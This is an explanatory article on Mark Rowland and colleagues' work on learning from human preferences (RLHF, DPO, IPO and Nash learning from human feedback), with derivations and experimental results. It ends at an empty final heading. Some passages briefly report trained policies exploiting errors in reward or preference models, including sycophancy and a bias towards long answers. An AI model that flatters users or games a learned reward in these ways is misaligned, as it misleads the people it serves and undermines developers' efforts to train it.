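# Mark Rowland's work on learning from human preferences and distributional reinforcement learning

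## Who is Mark Rowland, and what problem do his papers on human preferences address?

Mark Rowland is a research scientist at Google DeepMind in London. He works on the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from positive and negative feedback on its actions. In two 2023 papers, he and his co-authors examine how developers train language models on people's judgements of which answer is better, and question an assumption about human preferences behind the usual method. Most of his other work is on distributional reinforcement learning (predicting the full range of rewards an agent may collect, as well as the average) and on methods for ranking agents that play games.

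Rowland took a BA and an MMath at Cambridge and stayed for a PhD at Clare College, supervised by Richard Turner and John Aston, according to his profile at the Cambridge Machine Learning Group. His thesis, *Structure in Machine Learning* (July 2018), is split evenly between graphical models and Monte Carlo methods. Graphical models are networks of variables that influence one another, and he studied when fast approximate calculations on them are exact. Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity from random samples, and he proved that samples drawn at right angles to one another can give better estimates than independent ones. The profile doesn't say when he moved to DeepMind, but by February 2018 he was publishing on reinforcement learning with Will Dabney, Marc Bellemare and Rémi Munos, who have been regular co-authors since.

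Rowland's published work is technical and joint. The index ML Anthology lists 62 of his publications from 2016 to 2025, all with co-authors, and his own web page lists papers and a textbook. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) introduced a training method called identity preference optimisation (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Rowland is the second of its seven authors. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed a different training goal, taken from game theory, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. That paper has eighteen authors, nine of whom, including Rowland, share equal credit. In its impact statement, all eighteen write that the work has many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This joint statement doesn't show what any one of them thinks about the risks of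 AI.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

After its first training, a language model imitates text, much of which is not worth imitating. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers, which produces the reference policy, πref. A policy, written π, is the set of probabilities with which a model chooses each possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then improves πref in three steps.

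Developers first collect comparisons, in which a model writes two responses, y and y′, to a prompt x and a person picks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the central step of the method, because nobody has to give an answer an absolute score. Rafailov and colleagues point out that relative judgements are also often easier to obtain than expert demonstrations. The model that wrote the responses is called the behaviour policy, μ. It is often the same model as πref, but not always, since developers like to reuse public comparisons of another model's responses.

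People disagree about which response is better, so the theory uses the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′ given x. Nobody observes this probability directly. A dataset contains only individual judgments that one response is better than another, and very few of them for most pairs of responses.

The next step turns verdicts into scores by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every response a single score r, also called a reward, and assumes that the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between two scores:

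p(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Elo ratings in chess work similarly. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A gap of log 9, about 2.2, gives the higher-scoring response a 1/(1 + 1/9) = 9/10 chance. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these chances.

The formula implies more about people's preferences than it may seem to. Munos and colleagues use an example with three responses whose scores are 0, log 2 and log 9. The response at log 9 beats the one at 0 nine times in ten, and the response at log 2 beats the one at 0 two times in three. Those are odds of 9 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the top response must beat the middle one with odds of 9 to 2, which is a win rate of 9/11, or about 82%. If people chose the top response over the middle one only 60% of the time, no set of scores could reproduce all three results.

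To find the scores, developers train a reward model, a neural network that is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the response that won a comparison and y_l is the one that lost. A comparison's loss is about 0.11 when the network gives the actual winner a 90% chance, and about 2.30 when it gives the actual winner only a 10% chance. If human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows.

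The last step is the reinforcement learning proper. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (typically proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the language model so that responses with high scores become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ πref)

The left-hand term is the average score of the responses that π produces. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) over the responses that π produces. A response that is ten times as likely under π as under πref enters that average as log 10, about 2.3. The number τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

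This objective has an exact solution, and much of the later theory depends on it:

π*(y|x) ∝ πref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ)

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with the response's score. Suppose the reference model produces only two responses, equally often, and their scores differ by log 9. At τ = 1 the best policy gives the better response 90% of the time, which happens to match the share of people who prefer it. That figure is 75% at τ = 2 and almost 99% at τ = 0.5. As τ approaches zero it approaches 100%, although one person in ten prefers the other response.

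### Why the penalty is there

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy close to them. The penalty also preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximize the score would give its single best-scoring answer every time. Munos and colleagues add that developers may want the trained model to stay close to a policy they already know to be safe.

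Accuracy is probably the most important reason in practice, because a reward model is a stand-in for human judgement and a policy can exploit its errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists several ways this goes wrong, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a bias towards long answers. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report that as the policy moves away from πref, the reward model's score typically keeps rising, while the true quality of the responses rises at first and then falls. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it cannot correct the scores. If the labellers favoured flattery, flattering responses earn a high reward even when they are close to the reference model's own.

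### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF is laborious because developers have to train several large models and keep generating text from the language model throughout the final step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in May 2023, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The method reads the exact solution above backwards. That solution says which policy is best for a given set of scores. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the scores for which a given policy π would be best:

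r(x, y) = τ log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) + τ log Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too expensive for a language model. But Z(x) is the same for both responses in a comparison, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction of human choices in terms of the policy alone, and developers can fit the policy to the comparisons just as they would have fitted the reward model:

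L(π) = −E[log σ(τ log(π(y_w|x)/πref(y_w|x)) − τ log(π(y_l|x)/πref(y_l|x)))]

(Rafailov and colleagues write β where this formula has τ.) At the start of training π equals πref, so both logarithms are zero and the policy in effect gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Each training step then raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. The step is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. For the policy to express a 90% preference, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's must grow to 9 times its value under πref at τ = 1, and to 81 times at τ = 0.5. RLHF would arrive at the same ratios.

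In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with PPO did, and its responses in summarisation and single-turn dialogue were as good or better. DPO was also much simpler to run.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO share an optimum when human preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that this holds even when preferences do not fit it. For any set of scores, the reward model's loss equals the DPO loss of the policy those scores would produce, so the scores that minimise the first produce the policy that minimises the second. If Bradley–Terry scores misdescribe human preferences, both methods go wrong, so their agreement is not evidence that either has captured what people want. The proof requires that a best set of finite scores exists, and it assumes perfect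 optimisation. An actual reward model fits its data imperfectly, which affects how the two methods behave.

### Two assumptions

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start their paper from two approximations in RLHF. The first is that a single score for each response can replace people's choices between pairs of responses without losing information. The second is that a reward model stays accurate on responses unlike those it was trained on.

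The approximation about accuracy is easier to see in practice. People judged responses from μ, but during training the reward model scores responses from π, which changes with every update. If π changes a lot, the reward model is soon scoring kinds of text that no labeller saw, and the KL penalty is the main protection against scoring mistakes.

DPO avoids this approximation because it doesn't use a reward model to estimate the quality of new responses and learns only from pairs that people have compared. But it still has to assign probabilities to responses that nobody has compared. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem by Song and colleagues showing that methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons, as DPO does, need data covering the responses of every policy they might end up with, whereas reinforcement learning on fresh responses needs good coverage only of the best policy's responses.

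DPO still makes the approximation about scores. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry formula with the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward, so it can express only preferences that a list of scores can express. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this a strong structural restriction, and adds that annotators differ in ways that one shared reward function cannot always summarise. The clearest failure is with preferences that run in a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because no three scores can satisfy all three comparisons. As the 82% in the earlier example shows, scores can also fail to fit preferences that have a clear order.

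Both 2023 papers address this approximation. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wrote a general objective, ΨPO, directly in terms of the probability that people prefer one response to another, and derived IPO from it as a special case. Munos and colleagues kept a learned model of human judgement, but theirs compares two responses instead of scoring each one separately.

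## Why can RLHF and DPO overfit human preferences, and does IPO prevent it?

In ΨPO (Ψ-preference optimisation), the objective that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues built on preference probabilities instead of scores, the policy should maximise the following for each prompt:

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − τ KL(π ‖ πref), with y from π and y′ from μ

The response y is sampled from the policy being trained and compared with y′, which is sampled from the behaviour policy μ. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and it determines how much each level of preference for y over y′ contributes to the objective.

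If Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), ΨPO becomes RLHF. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so this choice of Ψ covers DPO too.

Log-odds rise steeply near certainty. Going from a 50% preference to 90% adds 2.20 to the log-odds, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. RLHF and DPO therefore reward the second increase slightly more, even though it means only 9 people in 1,000 changing their preference, compared with 400 for the first.

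### When one response always wins

Suppose everyone prefers y to y′. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so fitting the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap between the two rewards. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. An infinite gap divided by τ is still infinite, so y′ gets zero probability for any finite τ and the KL penalty has no effect.

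Small samples often look unanimous, even if real unanimity is rare. If people prefer one response to another 80% of the time, it will win three out of three comparisons about 51% of the time (0.8³ = 0.512). With a single comparison per pair, the observed preference is always 0% or 100%.

The problem is visible in DPO's loss. Write h for the change in the winner's log-probability, relative to the reference policy, minus the same change for the loser:

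h(y_w, y_l) = log(π(y_w)/πref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/πref(y_l))

For a pair that people have compared once, the loss is −log σ(τh), which keeps falling as h increases, so no finite h minimizes it. Developers can limit the overfitting by stopping training early, but then the size of h depends on the stopping time, when τ should control it.

RLHF has the same optimum as DPO in theory, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it overfits less in practice because its reward model underfits the preferences. Developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. Suppose it scores the winner 3 points above the loser, which corresponds to a 95% preference. The best policy then multiplies the reference policy's winner-to-loser probability ratio by about 20 at τ = 1 but by only 1.35 at τ = 10, so τ again limits how far the policy moves from the reference. DPO lacks this protection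 because it has no separate reward model. The argument is plausible, but the paper's experiments don't include RLHF.

A separate reward model may also help when the true reward is sparse. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, constructed a task in which only k of d features affect the true reward. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while reward learning that exploits the sparsity can reach about (k log d)/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the second is roughly fourteen times smaller, ignoring constants. With unlimited data, however, DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the policy network can represent the best policy but the reward model can't represent the true reward.

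### Identity preference optimisation

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy is a Ψ that cannot go to infinity. The simplest choice is the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which gives IPO. The policy now maximises its average chance of beating a response from μ, minus the KL penalty. The solution is

π*(y) ∝ πref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ)

where p(y ≻ μ) is the average chance that y beats a response from μ. This average lies between 0 and 1, so training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), or about 2.7 at τ = 1.

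Developers could estimate p(y ≻ μ) with a reward model and run reinforcement learning on it, but that would bring back the expense DPO was meant to avoid. The paper instead derives a loss that needs only the comparisons. Taking logarithms of the solution for two responses gives

h(y, y′) = (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ))/τ

A policy that satisfies this equation for every pair is optimal, so training can minimise the squared difference between the two sides. The right-hand side is unknown, but each comparison gives an outcome I, equal to 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that replacing the right-hand side with I/τ changes the average loss only by a constant. This works because h is the difference between a term for y and the same term for y′, and both responses are drawn independently from μ. Averaged over many pairs, the outcomes for a response approach its win rate.

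Each comparison counts twice, once in each order. The winner-first order contributes (h − 1/τ)² and the loser-first order contributes h². Adding them and completing the square leaves, up to constants,

L(π) = E[(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))²]

DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, whereas this one is smallest at h = 1/(2τ) and rises on either side.

Suppose πref and μ each produce two responses equally often, and everyone prefers the first. The first response's average win rate against μ is 3/4, because half of its comparisons are with itself and count as ties, each worth half a win. The second response's is 1/4. IPO gives the first response a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1, while DPO gives it a probability of 1 at all three values.

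In the same example, a lucky sample affects DPO more than IPO. If the true preference for the better response is 80%, then at τ = 1 DPO should give that response a probability of 80% and IPO should give it 57%. If the better response wins all three sampled comparisons, the probability rises to 100% under DPO and 62% under IPO.

IPO can restrain the policy too much. At τ = 1, the policy still gives a probability of 38% to a response that everybody rejected. A smaller τ would lower this probability, but it would also make the policy more extreme on every other pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) makes the related criticism that IPO uses the same target for slight and strong preferences, which strengthens the training signal on close pairs and weakens it on clear ones. When several people judge the same pair, their disagreements partly correct this. An 80% majority produces an average target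 of 0.3/τ, compared with 0.5/τ for a unanimous verdict. With one judgement per pair, the correction can come only from similar pairs in the data.

### The original experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO on small artificial problems, with no language model and a uniform reference policy. In the simplest problem, the dataset contained one comparison for each pair of three responses, in which A beat B and C, and B beat C. They trained each method for 18,000 steps and repeated every run with ten random seeds. DPO learned to choose A every time, whatever the value of τ. IPO stayed closer to the uniform policy as τ grew. Its exact solution at τ = 1 chooses A about 45% of the time, B 32% and C 23%.

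Another test concerned a response that never wins. DPO drove its probability to zero at every τ, and IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on τ. The authors expect this case to be common in real data, because most possible responses appear rarely or only once. (The dataset printed for this test leaves out the third response entirely and could not produce the result, so it is probably a misprint.)

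A larger problem had 1,000 responses that people liked equally and a dataset of 1,000 random comparisons. By chance, some responses won every comparison they were in, and many lost every one. DPO concentrated probability on the winners and gave the losers almost none. IPO also failed at low τ but came close to the uniform policy at higher τ. In a version with 100 responses, both methods approached the uniform policy as the data grew, and IPO needed only a fraction as many comparisons. However, the right answer in these problems was the reference policy itself, so they favour whichever method stays closer to it.

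The last test used four responses with these win rates:

| | against y1 | against y2 | against y3 | against y4 | average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Preferences among the first three responses form a cycle, and y4 beats all three. The paper reports that at τ = 0.1 IPO picked y4, while DPO picked y1 because y1 beats y2 99% of the time. But if every pair is equally common in the data, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the table gives scores of about 1.11 for y4, 0.26 for y1, 0 for y3 and −0.27 for y2, so DPO should pick y4 too. Uneven sampling of the pairs might explain the difference.

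### DPO and IPO on language models

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, placed DPO and IPO in a single family of losses and compared them on a language model. Rowland is one of the ten authors. They treat learning from comparisons as a classification problem, in which the task is to predict which of two responses won. Statisticians already have many convex loss functions for such problems, and each function f gives a way to train a policy:

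L(π) = E[f(β h(y_w, y_l))]

Here β corresponds to τ (for IPO, β = 2τ). The family also includes SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), another 2023 method that trains directly on comparisons.

| Method | f(z) | Effect of training once h is large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | h keeps growing, more and more slowly |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | h stops growing |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | h shrinks back to 1/β |

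At the start of training h is close to zero, and a smooth f is approximately

f(0) + f′(0)βh + ½f″(0)β²h²

Because f′(0) is negative, the middle term raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. The squared term pulls the policy back towards the reference. DPO therefore behaves much like IPO early in training, though its pull towards the reference is weaker at the same β. The two methods differ more as h grows.

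The squared term averages over responses from μ, whereas the KL divergence averages over responses from π. If π moves towards text that μ rarely generates, the squared term may hardly change while the KL divergence grows. Tang and colleagues saw this when they trained a summarisation model with the squared loss. The two quantities rose together under strong regularisation but not under weak regularisation.

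In the same summarisation task, an 11-billion-parameter preference model judged the summaries in place of humans. For every loss, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the peaks were about equally high. The squared loss did best at β near 1 and most of the others near 10. In a further comparison judged by Google's PaLM 2, the methods were again about level, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. DPO's KL divergence varied more than the other methods', as the theory predicts, but only slightly, and the effect was far smaller than in the toy problems.

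Tang and colleagues suggest that losses like DPO's behave reasonably in practice because people's preferences are almost never deterministic. That can't be the whole explanation, since the preference for a pair judged only once appears deterministic in the training data. A language model also uses the same parameters for every pair, so it probably cannot push all the gaps towards infinity before training ends. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which methods such as DPO often made only modest gains in preference accuracy, which suggests that real training stops well short of a perfect fit.

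Some researchers still choose IPO because its preferences are bounded. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) includes a training method based on IPO, on the grounds that DPO's implicit reward, unlike IPO's preferences, can grow until it overwhelms the KL term.

### Ratios and probabilities

IPO limits h, but h measures only how much the winner's probability has changed relative to the loser's. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, object that this doesn't constrain either probability on its own. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses 10% each. At τ = 1, IPO's target is a winner-to-loser ratio of e^0.5, or about 1.65. Probabilities of 12.4% and 7.5% meet the target, and so do 1.65% and 1%. Both pairs give the same loss, even though in the second the policy has moved most of the two responses'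 probability to responses that nobody compared.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that IPO's loss has a unique minimum, but the proof assumes that μ and πref can produce exactly the same responses and that the loss averages over all of them. Their appendix gives an example with three responses, one of which never appears in the data, where infinitely many policies minimise the loss. A dataset typically contains very few of the responses a language model could write to a prompt. Jiang and colleagues' alternative adds a term that directly rewards the policy for keeping the reference model's training examples likely.

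Several of Rowland's collaborators later observed this drift in language models, in a paper he did not co-author. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models with the IPO loss on four public datasets, either offline, on the fixed comparisons, or online, on new responses that a preference model judged during training. The winning responses in the datasets became less likely in every setting, most steeply in offline training. The offline models still improved at first without making the responses people had chosen more likely, so the fall doesn't mean that training failed.

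Tang and colleagues' main finding was that online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. They tested five explanations, none of which fully accounted for the gap: the variety of the data, its quality, the policy's accuracy at picking winners, the form of the loss and the size of the model. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from a policy close to the starting model. Under both kinds of training, the models eventually got worse as they moved further from the reference. IPO makes τ effective when the preference data are unanimous, but it doesn't stop a policy from exploiting errors in the judgements it learns from.

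### Dependence on the behaviour policy

IPO avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption, but it still gives each response a single score. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model cannot remove DPO's error when preferences don't fit a set of scores, because the differences between scores must add up to zero around any three responses. The same constraint applies to h in IPO. IPO's score still has a clear meaning for any preferences, including circular ones, because it is the response's average win rate against μ.

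That average depends on which responses μ produces. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study this dependence, since IPO's exact solution separates the effect of the behaviour policy from that of the reference policy. In the four-response table, y4 has the highest average, 0.69, when μ produces all four responses equally often. If μ instead produces y2 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, y1's average rises to 0.79 and y4's to only 0.73. With a uniform reference policy, IPO then makes y1 the most likely response, even though people prefer y4 to y1 three times out of four.

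## What should a model aim for when people's preferences conflict?

IPO's answer depends on μ because μ supplies the opponents. A method that looked for an unbeatable response would choose y4 in the four-response table whatever μ produced. But an unbeatable response doesn't always exist. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, each of whom ranks three responses consistently:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
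| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | y3 | y1 | y2 |
| 2 | y2 | y3 | y1 |
| 3 | y1 | y2 | y3 |

Two of the three people prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1. The group's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each person's are consistent. No set of scores for the three responses can represent this cycle. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

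Such circles are called Condorcet cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a list of scores can reproduce the majority's choice in every pair if and only if there are no cycles. Reproducing the size of each majority is harder, as the earlier example with the 82% win rate showed. They also proved that if at least three labellers rank the responses according to a standard random model, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real labellers don't rank at random, so we can't infer from this theorem how common cycles are in actual preference data.

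### The preference model and its equilibrium

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. It can represent a cycle of preferences because its estimates for different pairs don't have to follow from a single score for each response.

They also argue that a preference model depends less than a reward model on which responses developers sampled. A fitted reward model reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the data, so when no set of scores can fit the preferences, a different mix of responses produces different scores. Suppose nearly all the responses sampled in the three-person example are y2. The scores then mostly reflect how y1 and y3 do against y2, which puts y1 at the top and y3 at the bottom. The reward model predicts that y1 beats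 y3 80% of the time, but y3 actually wins two times in three. If nearly all the samples are y3, y2 gets the top score instead.

An ideal preference model avoids this problem, because the correct probability for a pair is the same however often the pair appears. In practice, preference models are still less accurate on pairs that differ from the ones people judged. On the paper's summarisation data, the preference model agreed with human verdicts about 78% of the time at best, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size.

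Developers still need a way to turn these probabilities into a policy. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) treats the problem as a game in which two players each choose a policy, π and π′. Each policy writes a response, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer that player's response. The goal is

π* = arg max_π min_π′ p(π ≻ π′)

This policy has the highest win rate against its worst-case opponent. If both players choose it, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, π* wins at least half the time against any rival. Munos and colleagues describe it as "preferred over any other alternative policy", but their definition also counts a policy as preferred if it wins exactly half the time. In the three-person example, the equilibrium chooses each response a third of the time and wins exactly half the time against every rival.

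A second example in the paper has three groups of people, each with an opinion about only one pair of responses. Group 1 prefers y2 to y1, group 2 prefers y1 to y3, and group 3 prefers y3 to y2. Group 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the others 1/3 + ε/2 each. At ε = 0.03, y2 beats y1 65.2% of the time, while y1 beats y3 and y3 beats y2 67.4% of the time each. The equilibrium gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, or 0.348 for y1, 0.348 for y2 and 0.303 for y3.

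Under reward maximisation without a KL penalty, a small change in the population can reverse the policy, whereas the equilibrium changes only slightly. If all pairs are equally common, y1 has the highest average win rate, at 50.75%, so the policy always picks y1. When ε turns negative, it always picks y2.

Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium suits diverse preferences better. This is true when preferences form a cycle, but not for disagreement in general. Liu and colleagues proved that the equilibrium mixes responses only when no response beats all the others. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the equilibrium without a penalty always gives that response, and the other 49% never get the one they prefer.

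Adding a KL penalty for each player makes the equilibrium unique and brings back some variety. The equilibrium then satisfies

π*(y) ∝ πref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π*)/τ)

This is IPO's solution with π* in place of μ. If the reference policy produces both responses equally often, the majority's choice in the 51–49 split gets a probability of 78% at τ = 0.008 and just over 50% at τ = 1.

Restricting the policy can make maximising reward conflict with maximising wins, even if preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. In the earlier example with scores of 0, log 2 and log 9, suppose the policy must produce the worst response twice as often as the best. Mixing the worst and best in that ratio has an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the middle response. Yet people prefer the middle response to the mixture 50.5% of the time. A KL penalty can act as a softer version of this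 restriction.

### Nash-MD

The equilibrium condition has π* on both sides, so it doesn't give the answer directly. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD (for "mirror descent", a standard optimisation method), approaches it in repeated steps:

1. Mix the current policy π_t with the reference policy geometrically, giving each response a probability proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) πref(y)^(ητ), where η is the step size.
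2. Improve against this mixture by multiplying each response's probability in it by exp(η p(y ≻ mixture)) and rescaling.
3. Use the result as the new current policy and repeat with a smaller η.

Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time, the reference policy chooses each with probability 50%, and the current policy chooses A with probability 80%. With τ = 1 and η = 0.5, the mixture chooses A with probability 67%. Compared with a response drawn from the mixture, A is preferred 60% of the time and B 30%, so the improvement step raises A's probability from 67% to 70%. Further steps bring it towards 57%, its probability at the equilibrium.

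For step sizes η = 2/(τ(t + 2)), Munos and colleagues proved that after T steps

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1))

The bound applies to the latest policy, a property known as last-iterate convergence. In many older methods for solving games, the latest policy may keep circling the equilibrium and only the average of all past policies converges. Using that average would mean storing many copies of a language model and generating text from them. Nash-MD needs only the current policy and the reference policy.

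The theorem doesn't explain the paper's results with language models. At the experiment's τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the bound is about 12.5. With a KL divergence that large, the trained policy could be hundreds of thousands of times less likely than the equilibrium policy to give the equilibrium's typical responses. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 1.25 million steps. The proof also assumes exact knowledge of the preferences and a tabular policy, which stores a separate probability for every response. The language-model version takes a single gradient step at a time and mixes the two policies token by token, which isn't the same as mixing whole responses. It keeps the reference policy's weight in the mixture fixed, but in the theorem this weight shrinks towards zero.

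### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising text. They trained T5X language models with 770 million parameters for 10,000 steps each, using either RLHF or a form of NLHF. The reward and preference models had three billion parameters and learned from the same 92,820 human comparisons. A much larger model, Google's PaLM 2 Large, then compared each pair of trained models on 2,000 samples, with a margin of error of at most ±2.3 percentage points.

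The main variable was the weight of the reference policy (the fixed starting model) in the opponent. At a weight of 0, the policy being trained plays against itself (self-play), and at 1 it learns the best response to the reference policy.

| Reference policy's weight | Win rate against RLHF |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
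| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (best response) | 14.8% |

The model with a weight of 0.125 also beat all the others in the comparison. But only two of the mixtures beat RLHF by more than the margin, which doesn't include chance differences between training runs. The dip at 0.25 suggests that these differences matter too.

The best-response model was trained to beat the starting model, but it did so only 94.3% of the time, the lowest figure for any trained model. The RLHF model did so 99.0% of the time. Munos and colleagues suspect that the best-response model learned to exploit errors in the preference model. It may also have stopped getting useful feedback, since a policy that wins nearly every comparison learns little about how to improve. Either problem could also affect IPO, which optimises against a fixed opponent too.

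Munos and colleagues say they wanted to show the method working on a language model, not to prove it superior. RLHF and NLHF used different learned models of human judgement, and the researchers did little tuning. No people judged the final summaries. The paper also doesn't report how often preferences between summaries were cyclic, so it is unclear whether handling cycles affected the result.

### Online IPO and self-play

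Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, including Rowland, showed in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) that IPO reaches the same equilibrium when trained online, with a preference model comparing pairs of responses from the current policy.

When IPO runs online, π replaces μ in its solution, which then becomes the equilibrium condition above. Calandriello and colleagues also proved that online IPO's average update points in the same direction as self-play's. In practice, online IPO differs from self-play by adjusting the probabilities of both responses after each comparison, which may make its updates less noisy. Online DPO has no such link to the game. With only two possible responses, it stays at the equilibrium only if people are evenly split.

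The paper's other method, IPO-MD, draws both responses from Nash-MD's geometric mixture. If the reference policy, πref, has a fixed weight w in that mixture, the policy settles at a different point from the original equilibrium. Mixing this final policy with πref gives the equilibrium for a stronger penalty, τ/(1 − w), which is about 1.14τ at w = 0.125. The language-model version of Nash-MD has the same fixed point.

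Calandriello and colleagues compared the methods on summarisation, again with 770-million-parameter policies and PaLM 2 as judge, and trained each method three times. Online IPO won 62.1% of comparisons against Nash-MD, 60.8% against online DPO and 79.1% against ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward model. The last figure probably overstates the advantage, because they chose the other methods' settings and stopping points by how often those methods beat a fixed reinforcement learning model. Online IPO and IPO-MD were too close to separate (51.5% to 48.5%), so IPO-MD's sampling from the mixture brought no measurable benefit.

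In the earlier experiment, by contrast, the best Nash-MD model beat self-play 59.2% of the time. Munos and colleagues point out that Calandriello and colleagues tuned each method separately, which could explain some of the differences. The ranking of these methods seems to depend heavily on such choices.

Training may not reach the equilibrium, even when the equilibrium is a resting point. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that self-play converges for some parameterised policies if the KL penalty is strong enough. They don't know whether convergence requires a strong penalty or only their proof does. In their small numerical games, self-play with a weak penalty sometimes got worse during training.

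Their remedy, Nash Prox, adds a second KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a slowly updated copy of itself. This steadies each step without tying the final policy more tightly to πref, and the version they analysed converges without requiring a minimum value of τ. On Gemma-3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, Nash Prox beat online IPO 56.3% of the time and online DPO 53.4% of the time, with a larger Gemma model as judge. Online DPO narrowly beat online IPO, the reverse of Calandriello and colleagues' result. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of this test because sampling from its mixture was too slow, with each configuration estimated to take on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours.

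### Is the equilibrium a good compromise?

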